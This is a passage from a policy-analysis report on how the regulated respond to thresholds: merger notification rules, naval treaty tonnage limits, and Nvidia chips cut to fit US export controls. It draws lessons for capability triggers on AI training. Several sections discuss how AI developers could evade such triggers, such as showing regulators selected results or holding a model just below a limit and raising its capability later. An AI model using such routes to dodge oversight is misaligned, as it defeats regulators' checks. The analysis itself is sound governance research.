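Mergers became less common in both groups, but the mix changed among newly exempt mergers. Wollmann estimates that the higher threshold led to 324 additional mergers between competitors a year. The estimate depends somewhat on the comparison group, falling to 235 when he leaves out deals above $150 million and to 241 when he leaves out the software industry.

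Wollmann's study shows that review had been deterring mergers that companies wanted to make, and that they made them once it stopped. It does not show bunching, because the extra mergers could be anywhere in the exempt range, and a company buying a rival for $20 million had no need to adjust the price. Wollmann did not try to measure bunching at $50 million, because companies like round numbers. His data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in any of the $100,000 bands he counted on either side. The Act also forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification.

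Stapp (2019) objected in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that more mergers between competitors do not prove that customers suffered. Evidence on harm came from a single industry, dialysis. Wollmann found in *How to Get Away with Merger* that exempt mergers between dialysis providers almost completely escaped enforcement, increased concentration and worsened care, as measured by hospitalisation and death rates.

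### Buying a drug project to end it

In the early 2000s the drug company Questcor had a monopoly in the United States on a hormone treatment for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a competing drug then in development, and did not develop it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tried to estimate how often companies buy potential competitors' drugs and stop developing them.

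The data don't record buyers' motives, so "Killer Acquisitions" examines what happened to the projects they bought. It follows more than 16,000 drug projects through changes of owner and counts an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same kind of disease that worked by the same mechanism. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4 percent less likely to show further development than other acquired projects, though the two groups had developed at similar rates before. The drop was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and among buyers whose own patents still had years to run, where a buyer has most to lose from a new competitor.

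To turn this into a share of acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that overlapping purchases come in two kinds. A fraction n are made to end the project, which then has no chance of development. The rest continue at the same yearly rate as projects without overlap, 17.5 percent. The observed rate for overlapping projects is 13.4 percent, so

13.4% = n × 0 + (1 − n) × 17.5%

and n is 23.4 percent. Overlapping projects make up 22.7 percent of those acquired, and 23.4 percent of 22.7 percent is 5.3 percent of all acquisitions. Using the rate for projects that nobody bought, 19.9 percent, raises the answer to 7.4 percent. That is 46 to 63 acquisitions a year.

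The calculation attributes the whole gap to purchases made to kill a project, even though a buyer who changed its mind later would look the same in the data. Cunningham and colleagues did check several innocent explanations. Overlapping buyers did not pay significantly less, as they might have for a failing project. Only 22 percent of the inventors moved to the buyer, so it is unlikely that most buyers mainly wanted the staff.

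Cunningham and colleagues then looked for bunching at the higher notification threshold, because drug start-ups are usually too small for the lower one to apply. The higher threshold started at $200 million in 2001 and is now $535.5 million. Within 5 percent of it, only overlapping deals cluster just below the threshold. Buyers or their successors had discontinued 94.6 percent of the projects acquired just below the threshold, compared with 83.3 percent of those acquired just above. At an invented threshold a quarter lower, they found no significant difference. Only 1.79 percent of the projects just below the real threshold reached the market, which is what one drug in 56 would give, so the samples are probably small.

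### Pricing a deal to stay below the threshold

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) provides the main evidence for bunching outside the drug industry. It found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the lower threshold. The study sorted 19,886 deals from 2001 to early 2020 into bins $2.5 million wide and predicted the number in each bin from the average of its two neighbours. The bin just below the threshold held 176 deals against a predicted 121, and the bin just above held 96 against a predicted 141.

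This method overstates the break because each prediction uses a bin that the threshold has distorted. The predictions imply about 146 deals in the next bin down and 106 in the next bin up. A straight line between these would put about 133 deals just below the threshold, so the excess is closer to a third than to 45 percent. The excess is still large, and rounding does not seem to explain it. There was no break among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt, or when Kepler and colleagues assigned each year the following year's threshold.

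The typical deal in the spike sits $1 million to $1.8 million below the threshold. To get it there, buyer and seller would have had to take something like $1.5 million to $2.7 million off the price, and the contracts suggest how they did it:

- Some buyers paid to extend liability insurance for the seller's directors and officers, which Kepler and colleagues value at $1.24 million on average.
- In 80 percent of deals just below the threshold, the seller's chief executive stayed on or kept a stake, against 68 percent just above.
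- Buyers just below the threshold accepted a larger deductible, the amount of loss they would bear themselves before claiming against the seller.
- An earnout, a payment that depends on how the business does later, appeared in 16 percent of deals just below and 11 percent just above. The buyer's board has to estimate the fair value of a deal with an earnout, which leaves room for a convenient estimate.

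Most of this bunching is a change in how deals are reported. The same buyer still buys the same company, but part of the payment takes a form that isn't included in the deal price.

A legal ban on such avoidance may deter some companies. Kepler and colleagues note that Wollmann found no bunching among dialysis deals and attributed this to the legal risk. In the wider economy, the ban has evidently not been enough to prevent bunching.

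### Which deals move

Counting the deals below a threshold does not show whether the harmful ones are among them. Suppose that without the threshold there would be 100 deals in the bin just below that value and 100 in the bin just above it, with 10 harmful deals in each. The threshold then leads 20 deals to move from the upper bin to the lower one.

| | Deals below | Harmful | Deals above | Harmful |
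|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deals move | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 move, chosen at random | 120 | 12 | 80 | 8 |
| 20 move, 8 of them harmful | 120 | 18 | 80 | 2 |

The last two rows produce the same histogram, but in the last row 90 percent of the harmful deals escape review. Regulators who examined only the deals reported to them would find very few problems and might conclude that the threshold was too low. This selection effect arises because parties who expect a quick clearance have little reason to lower the price even slightly to avoid review, whereas direct competitors may gain a great deal by avoiding it.

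The best evidence for selection is the drug study, where only overlapping deals bunched. The evidence from other industries is less clear. Kepler and colleagues report that, after adjusting for industry, year and deal value, mergers between competitors were 6.6 percentage points more likely than other deals to fall just below the threshold instead of just above it. The effect came mainly from competitors in the same state. In the raw data, competitors made up 28 percent of deals just below the threshold and 26 percent of those just above, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

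Outcomes after mergers cannot show whether companies adjust deals to fit below the threshold. Profit margins in an industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more after competitors merged just below the threshold than after they merged just above it. Companies may have moved worse deals below the threshold, or regulators may have blocked or required changes to the worst ones above it. Aggarwal and Baxamusa's *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* examines purchases of publicly traded companies, whose prices are hard to manipulate. Exempt deals were still followed by less research spending and less patenting than reported ones. A threshold can therefore exempt harmful mergers even when nobody adjusts a price to fit under it.

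### Challenges below the threshold

Regulators can still challenge a merger that is too small to require notification, before or after it closes, but they seldom do. In Wollmann's figures, investigations of newly exempt deals fell from 7.5 per 100 mergers to fewer than one. The second figure is an estimate, because he could see only the Justice Department's investigations of unreported deals and doubled them to allow for the FTC's.

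Regulators first have to find a deal, and the parties can make that harder. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) that about 60 percent of mergers from 1994 to 2011 had no published price. After 2001, mergers without a published price increased by nearly 50 percent relative to those with one. Law firms warn clients that announcing an exempt deal can attract attention. Studies that compare prices with the threshold, including the one by Kepler and colleagues, mostly have to leave out deals without a published price.

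Challenges to unreported deals have become more common, according to Kepler and colleagues, and in 2020 the FTC ordered Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft to disclose unreported acquisitions going back to 2010. The remedy can be harsher when regulators act late, because they may have to break up a merged business. That threat presumably deters some companies, but it did not prevent the rise in mergers between competitors after 2001.

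### What carries over to a capability trigger

A capability trigger would also rely on a proxy, using log-perplexity or a test score to stand in for danger roughly as a deal's price stands in for lost competition. Some dangerous models would score below the trigger. Developers would also know more than regulators, just as merging companies know how closely they compete, because developers see a model's behaviour during training and choose which results to pass on. If regulators examined only models above the trigger and found them mostly safe, they would learn little about the models below it.

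Whether the most dangerous models would cluster below the trigger depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Notifying a merger leads to a review, and the parties have the most to lose from a review when their deal is harmful. A trigger that led to a safety evaluation would create the same incentive, because developers who suspected their models would fail would have the most reason to stay below it. An automatic halt would stop safe and dangerous models alike, so developers of dangerous models would not have this extra reason to stay below the trigger. Some developers might still have more to lose from a halt than others, but they would not necessarily be the ones with the most dangerous models.

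Two merging companies can agree on a price to the dollar, and many settled on one within 2 percent of the threshold. AI developers cannot control a model's capability that precisely, so the lack of a spike just below a trigger would be weak evidence that they had not tried to avoid it.

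## Warship limits in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their warships. Of all the older cases, it is the closest in form to an international limit on AI, because a few rivals that distrusted one another agreed on fixed limits for a measured quantity. Each navy had to care what the others built, since their ships might one day fight each other, whereas a company that prices a merger just under the notification threshold need not care how other companies price theirs.

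The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) set its strictest limits on capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. It capped the eventual total tonnage of these ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches across the bore. With a few listed exceptions, no country could start building one until November 1931. Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage totals.

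Other warships faced a limit on individual size but none on numbers. This mattered most for cruisers, fast ships that scouted for the battle fleet and attacked or protected merchant shipping. A cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and a country could build as many as it could afford. A ship of 10,001 tons was legally a capital ship. It counted against the national total, and few countries could begin building one during the ten-year pause. The threshold was therefore a notch, where one extra ton could bar a navy from building the ship at all.

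The treaty measured ships by standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, guns, ammunition, food and drinking water aboard, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The American cruiser Pensacola had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons and weighed 11,512 tons fully loaded, so about a fifth of its full weight did not count toward the limit. The exclusion suited navies that had to cross the Pacific, since they could carry more fuel without using up their allowance.

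### Cruisers at the limit

After 1922 the major navies built cruisers close to both limits. The Pensacola carried ten 8-inch guns. Britain's County-class ships carried eight and displaced about 10,000 tons, and Japan declared exactly 10,000 tons for the ships of its Nachi and Atago classes. An article in the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute (1931) put the number of these "treaty cruisers" worldwide at about seventy.

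By then the same powers had signed a second treaty, in London in April 1930. It finally set cruiser totals for the three largest navies, with separate totals for cruisers with larger and smaller guns. The figures below come from the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, except for the averages, which are calculated from those figures.

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
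|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Their total tonnage | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Average per ship | 10,000 | 9,787 | 9,033 |
| Total tonnage with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |

The American average is exactly the 1922 limit. The British total equals thirteen ships of 10,000 tons plus two of 8,400, and Britain did stop at thirteen County-class cruisers before turning to a smaller design. The Japanese total fits eight ships of 10,000 tons and four of 7,100.

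### Whether the limit pulled ships up

Cruisers may have clustered at 10,000 tons because the treaty kept navies from building the bigger ships they wanted, much as a tax notch holds back a taxpayer. The limit may instead have led navies that would have been content with smaller cruisers to build up to it, an effect that an ordinary tax notch does not have.

Some navies already wanted ships of this size before 1922. Britain began its Hawkins class in 1916, with 7.5-inch guns on about 9,800 tons. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, an online history of the type, the American navy had already spent two years designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and had concluded that nothing smaller was worth building, given the distances in the Pacific. On this account, the negotiators set the limit at a size that was already favoured.

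Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, gives the treaty a larger role. He considers the heavy cruiser's design almost exclusively determined by the limits, because naval architects wanted the most powerful ship that would fall outside the rules for capital ships. The U.S. Naval Institute article of 1931 takes a similar view of Europe, saying that the First World War had given navies there no reason to want such ships. It acknowledges that the American navy felt it needed them "because they are the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class", and because other countries had them.

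British behaviour supports Hall. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, Britain wanted 70 cruisers, each smaller than 10,000 tons, to protect its trade, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog. The United States proposed a total of around 250,000 tons, which would have allowed 70 cruisers less than 3,600 tons each, and the talks failed. Yet Britain was building its County class at the 10,000-ton limit throughout this period. A smaller cruiser was cheaper, but it might meet a Japanese or American one with heavier guns. So the limit probably made British cruisers larger and had little effect on the size of American ones.

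Limits on fleet totals did not have the same effect. Hall finds that Britain and the United States kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines well below the totals in the London treaty for its first four years. Neither government expected a war soon, both wanted to save money, and both thought the next conference might lower the totals again. Only Japan kept its fleet near the maximum in every class. A likely reason for the difference is that an undersized cruiser could lose a battle to a single opponent, while keeping the whole fleet below its total saved money as long as peace lasted.

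### Competition in other kinds of ship

With battleships frozen, the navies competed in types of ship that had no limit on total tonnage. The publisher's description of *Warships After Washington*, a study by the naval historian John Jordan, notes a shift of emphasis to large cruisers. Hall judges that by 1929 Britain and the United States were close to a cruiser race that would have taken both fleets well above the totals agreed in London in 1930. France and Italy did not accept those totals and kept building against each other, and the French submarine force grew larger than the British one.

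The treaty limits don't explain all of this, since aircraft and submarines were improving quickly after the war and navies would have wanted more of them under any rules. But the 1930 London treaty closed several gaps in the earlier text, which suggests where negotiators had seen or feared evasion. Under the 1922 treaty, a ship counted as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller carrier did not count toward its country's carrier allowance. The 1930 definition covered carriers of any size. The new treaty also capped destroyers at 1,850 tons and allowed only 16 percent of each country's destroyer tonnage to go into ships above 1,500 tons.

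Each repair to the treaty limits created another threshold. The London treaty let countries fit flight decks to up to a quarter of their cruiser tonnage without counting those ships as carriers. Within 18 months the American navy was considering a cruiser with eight 6-inch guns and a flight deck, though it never built one.

The division of cruisers by gun caliber, at 6.1 inches, had a larger effect. The negotiators clearly thought an 8-inch ship was worth more per ton, since the United States could exchange each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of cruisers with smaller guns. But the treaty did not require ships with smaller guns to be smaller. The 1931 article pointed out that a 6-inch gun could fire two or three times as many shots a minute as an 8-inch gun. It predicted that a fast ship with nine to twelve 6-inch guns would beat a treaty cruiser at short range.

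Japan went further with its Mogami class, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, exactly the largest calibre allowed. The United States replied with the Brooklyn class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns on nearly 10,000 tons. After the treaties expired, Japan replaced the Mogamis' guns with 8-inch guns. A navy could thus build a ship that complied with the limit but needed only new turrets to exceed it.

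### Under-declared tonnage

The treaties allowed cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons, but declaring a heavier ship at 10,000 tons was a breach. This was misreporting, like that of French employers who left a worker or two out of their headcount. The table compares the limit with the tonnage of three groups of cruisers.

| Cruisers | Limit or declared tonnage | Actual tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| Pensacola class, United States | 10,000 | 9,100 |
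| Nachi and Atago classes, Japan | 10,000 | About 13,000, reportedly |
| Admiral Hipper class, Germany | 10,000 | 15,910 as designed |

The figure for the Japanese ships comes from Hall, who treats the excess as deliberate evasion. The figure is less certain than it looks, because a ship's weight depends on what is aboard. A fully loaded Pensacola would also have exceeded 10,000 tons without breaking any rule. The German figure has a similar problem because German design tonnage included some fuel, but fuel can't account for an excess of nearly 6,000 tons. Germany had not signed the Washington treaty, and its limit came from a later agreement with Britain that allowed it five cruisers of 10,000 tons.

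The signatories had little means of checking whether each other's ships met the limits. The 1922 treaty required each signatory to report the tonnage and dimensions of new capital ships and carriers, but not of cruisers. The 1930 London treaty extended this requirement to cruisers, but it still relied on each country's own figures, with no inspectors to verify them.

The treaties excluded fuel from a ship's standard weight, which made false figures harder to detect from outside. An extra 3,000 tons would make a ship as long and wide as the Pensacola float roughly four feet deeper. But the Pensacola's full weight was already 2,400 tons more than its standard weight. A foreign officer who saw a cruiser low in the water could not easily tell whether it had too much armour or full tanks.

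### The halt in battleship building

The Washington treaty was a literal halt for capital ships. The historian William Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* describes the American opening offer as a "stop now" proposal that would end new construction for the three largest battle fleets and leave them in a ratio of 5:5:3, with Japan third. The American navy's advisory board had proposed levels about twice as high, and it protested without success.

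This halt began on an agreed date rather than at a trigger, so no navy could postpone it by building less. But countries had reasons to build faster before it began. Hall recounts that in early 1921 Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the British navy, argued for new battleships partly because Britain needed something to bargain with in any future talks. The government funded preparatory work on four. At the conference, Japan insisted that its new battleship Mutsu was already complete and should not be scrapped. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States could finish two more and Britain could build two new ones.

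The naval treaty negotiations provide some of the best historical evidence for the prediction that AI developers would speed up before a halt. A ship that a country had finished, or could plausibly claim to have finished, was worth more in the bargaining than one it had only planned.

The halt also removed many planned ships. Hall gives the number of capital ships each navy would have had in service or under construction by 1923–24 under the plans authorised by January 1919. The second column shows how many ships the treaty listed for retention.

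| | Under the 1919 plans | Kept under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 43 | 22 |
| United States | 35 | 18 |
| Japan | 22 | 10 |

The comparison overstates what the treaty achieved, because some of these ships would have gone unbuilt anyway for lack of money. British naval spending had already fallen from £334 million in 1918–19 to £84 million in 1920–21. But the pause held, and in 1930 the three largest naval powers extended it to the end of 1936 and agreed to take nine more capital ships out of their fighting fleets.

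Writers disagree about whether this was a success. *Treaty Cruiser* concludes that the treaty replaced a race in battleships with a race in cruisers. The 1931 article complained that the limits had forced an expensive new type on every navy and would raise spending "all along the line". StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* expects that without the treaties there would have been a ruinous battleship race by the mid-1920s, and that Japan would have run out of money first and then had to give up its status as a first-class naval power or go to war. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his study, Jordan, unlike many earlier writers, does not think the treaty was disastrous for any signatory.

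Both judgements can be true, because the race that shifted to cruisers was smaller than the battleship race that the treaty stopped. Seventy cruisers of 10,000 tons weigh as much as twenty battleships of 35,000 tons. The treaty lists had fifty fewer capital ships than the plans of 1919, though some of those fifty were older and lighter than 35,000 tons. Hall, who does not admire the system, accepts that the Washington treaty brought real disarmament in capital ships, and that a cruiser or battleship launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier.

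His main criticism is that the ratio offended Japanese naval officers and nationalists and weakened the liberal politicians who had accepted it, while the limits came to restrain Britain and the United States more than Japan. Japanese delegates walked out of the next London conference in January 1936. A U.S. Naval Institute article on the walkout cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who dated the start of a new naval race to the conference's failure.

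### From tonnage to capability

Frontier AI developers are also few, and they watch each other closely and doubt each other's word. A model's value, like a cruiser's, depends partly on what rivals have, so a developer would probably not stay far below a trigger while its competitors built just under it. But a capability trigger has less room to raise developers' targets than the 10,000-ton limit had to raise the size of cruisers, because frontier developers are already trying to build the most capable models they can.

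Reaching the cruiser limit also had different consequences from reaching a trigger for a halt. A navy that launched a cruiser of 10,000 tons could start another the next day, and other countries' shipbuilding was unaffected. If the first model to meet a trigger stopped training everywhere, a developer close to it would have to weigh its own lost progress against the progress its rivals would lose. The cruiser record offers no evidence about that choice. The bargaining over Mutsu is a closer comparison, because every country knew that a general halt was coming and wanted its own ships exempted.

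Naval architects could also aim at the limit because they calculated a ship's weight before construction began, though the Pensacola still came out 9 percent under. The naval evidence therefore applies better to a threshold in training compute than to one in capability, which developers learn only after training. It also applies to AI chips, which manufacturers have designed to meet American export limits.

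Compliance with limits on AI would also be harder to check. According to Hall, naval limits were relatively successful because warships were easy to measure and compare, hard to hide, slow to build and useless for anything but war. Even so, Japan apparently built whole classes of cruisers well over the limit. An AI model can be copied in hours and run out of sight in an ordinary data centre, and the same model can serve civilian and military users. Its developer might also be able to hold it just below a trigger and raise its capability later with a little more training, much as Japan later fitted larger guns to its Mogami-class cruisers.

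## AI chips designed under American export limits

American export limits on AI chips let researchers compare a product designed to meet the limits with the one the company would otherwise have sold, which is rarely possible in the older cases. Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips, sold its full designs in most countries and reduced versions in China. Economists studying French firms, by contrast, have to estimate how large those firms would have been without the rules that apply at 50 employees.

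The limits date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, began requiring a licence to send powerful AI chips to China. It would refuse most applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once:

- A processing performance of 4,800. This is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.
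- A transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) between the chip and other chips, not counting memory chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave some of their processing power idle.

Both limits were just low enough to cover the A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 GB/s.

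### The A800 and H800

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia had to reduce only one number. To make the A800, it cut the A100's transfer rate to 400 GB/s and left the processing performance unchanged, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The H800 was a similar version of the A100's successor, the H100, whose processing performance of about 15,800 was more than three times the limit.

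Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reports that Nvidia cut the H100's transfer rate by about half and would not give the exact figure. The article suggests it was around 300 GB/s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that trained its models on H800s, later put the rate at 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s on the H100.

Nvidia could have stayed closer to the limit. The A100 has twelve links of 50 GB/s each, so a version with eleven would have reached 550 GB/s. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that Nvidia was leaving room to sell China a 500 GB/s chip the following year.

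The reduction was a real response, since an A800 exchanges data more slowly than an A100. BIS relied on the highest figures the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, which left some room for a reporting response. But it also counted any chip that could be reprogrammed to reach the limits, and Nvidia said the A800 could not be. BIS thus guarded against a repeat of what happened with Japan's cruisers, which complied with a treaty and were later fitted with larger guns.

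### The 2023 limits and the chips that followed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spent much of the next year revising the limits with its industry advisory committees, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule, released in October 2023, dropped the transfer rate as a test, so a chip with high processing performance could no longer avoid the limits by transferring data slowly (BIS, 2023).

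The rule kept the processing measure, now called total processing performance, and added performance density, which is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, explains that density was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. If a designer splits a chip with a performance of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres into two equal halves, each half has a performance of only 3,000 but still has a density of 7.5.

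The limits on chips designed or marketed for data centres included a middle band, and an exception let companies export chips in that band after notifying BIS. Export Compliance Daily gives the figures for the band, and Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the exception.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | To export to China |
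|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS |

The rule covered chips for other uses, such as gaming cards, only if they scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,285.

Nvidia answered with the H20 for data centres and the RTX 4090D for gaming. The next table compares all four reduced chips with the limits they had to stay below. The scores for the newer two are their specified speeds multiplied by the number of bits. The H20's specified speed is 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and the RTX 4090D's is about 588 trillion at 8 bits.

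| Chip | First public | Rule in force | Limit | Chip's value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2022 | 600 GB/s between chips | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2022 | 600 GB/s between chips | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| H20 | November 2023 | October 2023 | Performance of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| H20 | November 2023 | October 2023 | Density of 3.2 | 2.9 | 9% |
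| RTX 4090D | December 2023 | October 2023 | Performance of 4,800 | About 4,708 | 1.9% |

Four chips from one company are too few for a histogram, but the original designs can replace the fitted curve as the baseline for comparison. The RTX 4090D is an RTX 4090 with about 11 percent less processing performance, which is roughly the smallest cut Nvidia could make to meet the limit. Nvidia cut the H20 much further, to about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but it was still within 32 points of a limit that would have required notice to BIS.

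### High memory bandwidth in the H20

The H20 was weak only in what the 2023 rule limited. It reads from its own memory at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. The 2022 rule had expressly excluded memory traffic, and the 2023 rule did not limit it either. BIS had also stopped limiting the transfer rate between chips, so the H20 has a rate of 900 GB/s, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's.

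A model generates text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's stored values from memory. Reading them often takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth can matter more than processing performance when running a trained model.

This is the clearest case of steering in the histories so far. The H20 ran large models well but was poorly suited to training them. It became more useful as developers released models that reason at length before answering, because those models produce far more text.

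AI developers might find it harder to stay below a capability trigger than Nvidia did to stay below a chip limit. Nvidia could switch off parts of a finished design, but skills in a language model tend to improve together, and a developer may not know how to limit one without damaging the others.

### How quickly Nvidia responded

Nvidia's reduced chips appeared within weeks or months of each rule, while the government's next restriction came a year or more after the rule.

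| Rule | Time until a compliant chip was public | Time until the next restriction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800: 33 days or less; H800: about five months | About 12 months |
| October 2023 | H20: about three weeks; RTX 4090D: about ten weeks | About 18 months |

The A800 figure measures the time from the rule's release on 7 October 2022 to 9 November, when *NVIDIA Is Selling A Watered Down Version Of Its A100 GPU* (Law, 2022) described the chip. This makes Nvidia look faster than it was, because the company had known since the end of August that it needed a licence to send the A100 to China. Nvidia said A800 production began in its third quarter, which ended on 30 October. The H20 figure also needs care, because news reports described the chip in early November 2023 but distributors did not take orders until around February 2024.

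Even so, Nvidia could not have designed a new AI chip from scratch in that time. It moved quickly because it was reducing the performance of chips it already made. A frontier developer that wanted to release a weaker version of an existing model could probably act as fast. But if a halt were triggered by what a developer has trained rather than by what it sells, releasing a weaker version would not avoid the halt, because the model that met the trigger would already exist.

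Some companies had asked BIS for longer notice before a rule took effect. BIS replied in the 2023 rule that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. This is an official expectation, not a measurement, but it supports the prediction that people speed up when they know a restriction is coming. The same concern would apply to a halt on training announced months in advance.

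### Training on reduced chips

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the best-known record of what a developer could do with the H800, DeepSeek describes training a large language model on 2,048 of the chips. The full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran continuously. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. In DeepSeek's tests, the model performed about as well as leading closed models of the time.

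The slower connections caused DeepSeek trouble. Its model divides work among many specialised parts on different machines, so the chips have to exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek limited how many machines each piece of text could be sent to, wrote its own communication software, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, for communication. Some of this effort would have been worthwhile on H100s too, so the export rule does not account for all of the 15 percent.

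These figures come from the company and cover only one model, but they suggest that cutting the transfer rate made training less efficient without preventing it. The rule was based on the premise that training large models requires fast connections, but DeepSeek's engineers partly made up for slower ones with software. A trigger based on any single input to AI training has this weakness, because developers can substitute other inputs.

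### Compliance or evasion

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control". Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight quoted by HotHardware, called it "a repackaged A100 GPU designed to avoid the recent Commerce Department trade restrictions". Both descriptions are accurate. BIS had published exact limits and a worked example of how to calculate a chip's score, and designing a chip below those limits broke no rule.

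US officials objected that Nvidia was defeating the purpose of the limits. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS explained the 2023 revision by saying that some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it enabled China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day".

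Her warning amounted to a different kind of rule from a published limit, which lets a company know what it may sell. If an official may ban any chip that comes too close to the limit, a company has a reason to leave a wide margin. Nvidia still went ahead with the H20, and the government did not restrict it for more than a year.

The officials had the better argument about what the limits achieved, but blaming Nvidia does little to help regulators. The chips complied with the 2022 rules, which let a company keep all of a chip's processing performance if it slowed the chip's connections. A ban on deliberate avoidance, like the one in American merger law, would have required BIS to distinguish a chip scaled back to meet the limits from an ordinary cheaper one, and chipmakers routinely sell both.

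### From limits to licences

In April 2025 the US government stopped exports of the H20, and three months later it told Nvidia they could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia told investors that the April restriction covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its transfer rate to other chips. The government was now restricting the features that made the H20 attractive.

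Memory bandwidth then became part of the published limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January 2026. Under this rule, the bureau reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify for case-by-case review.

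The MI325X scores about 20,900, less than half a percent below the new limit. AMD was selling the chip before the limit existed, and BIS evidently set the limit so that the chip would fall below it. In a histogram, though, the MI325X would look like another chip designed to comply. An unusual number of products just below a threshold can therefore mean that regulators moved the threshold to fit existing products.

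Several conditions in the 2026 rule make it harder to design a chip for the limit:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero.
- The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.
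- An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment, so BIS no longer relies on the manufacturer's brochure.

This shows that regulators can prevent the response they saw in 2022 and 2023, though here they also allowed far more powerful chips. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

The US government approved exports of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. But in July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. China was limiting imports to encourage its companies to use domestic chips. By August it had approved the first deliveries to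 ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Both governments now decide which shipments to allow, so a chip's exact score matters less to whether it reaches China.

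### A threshold for rented computing

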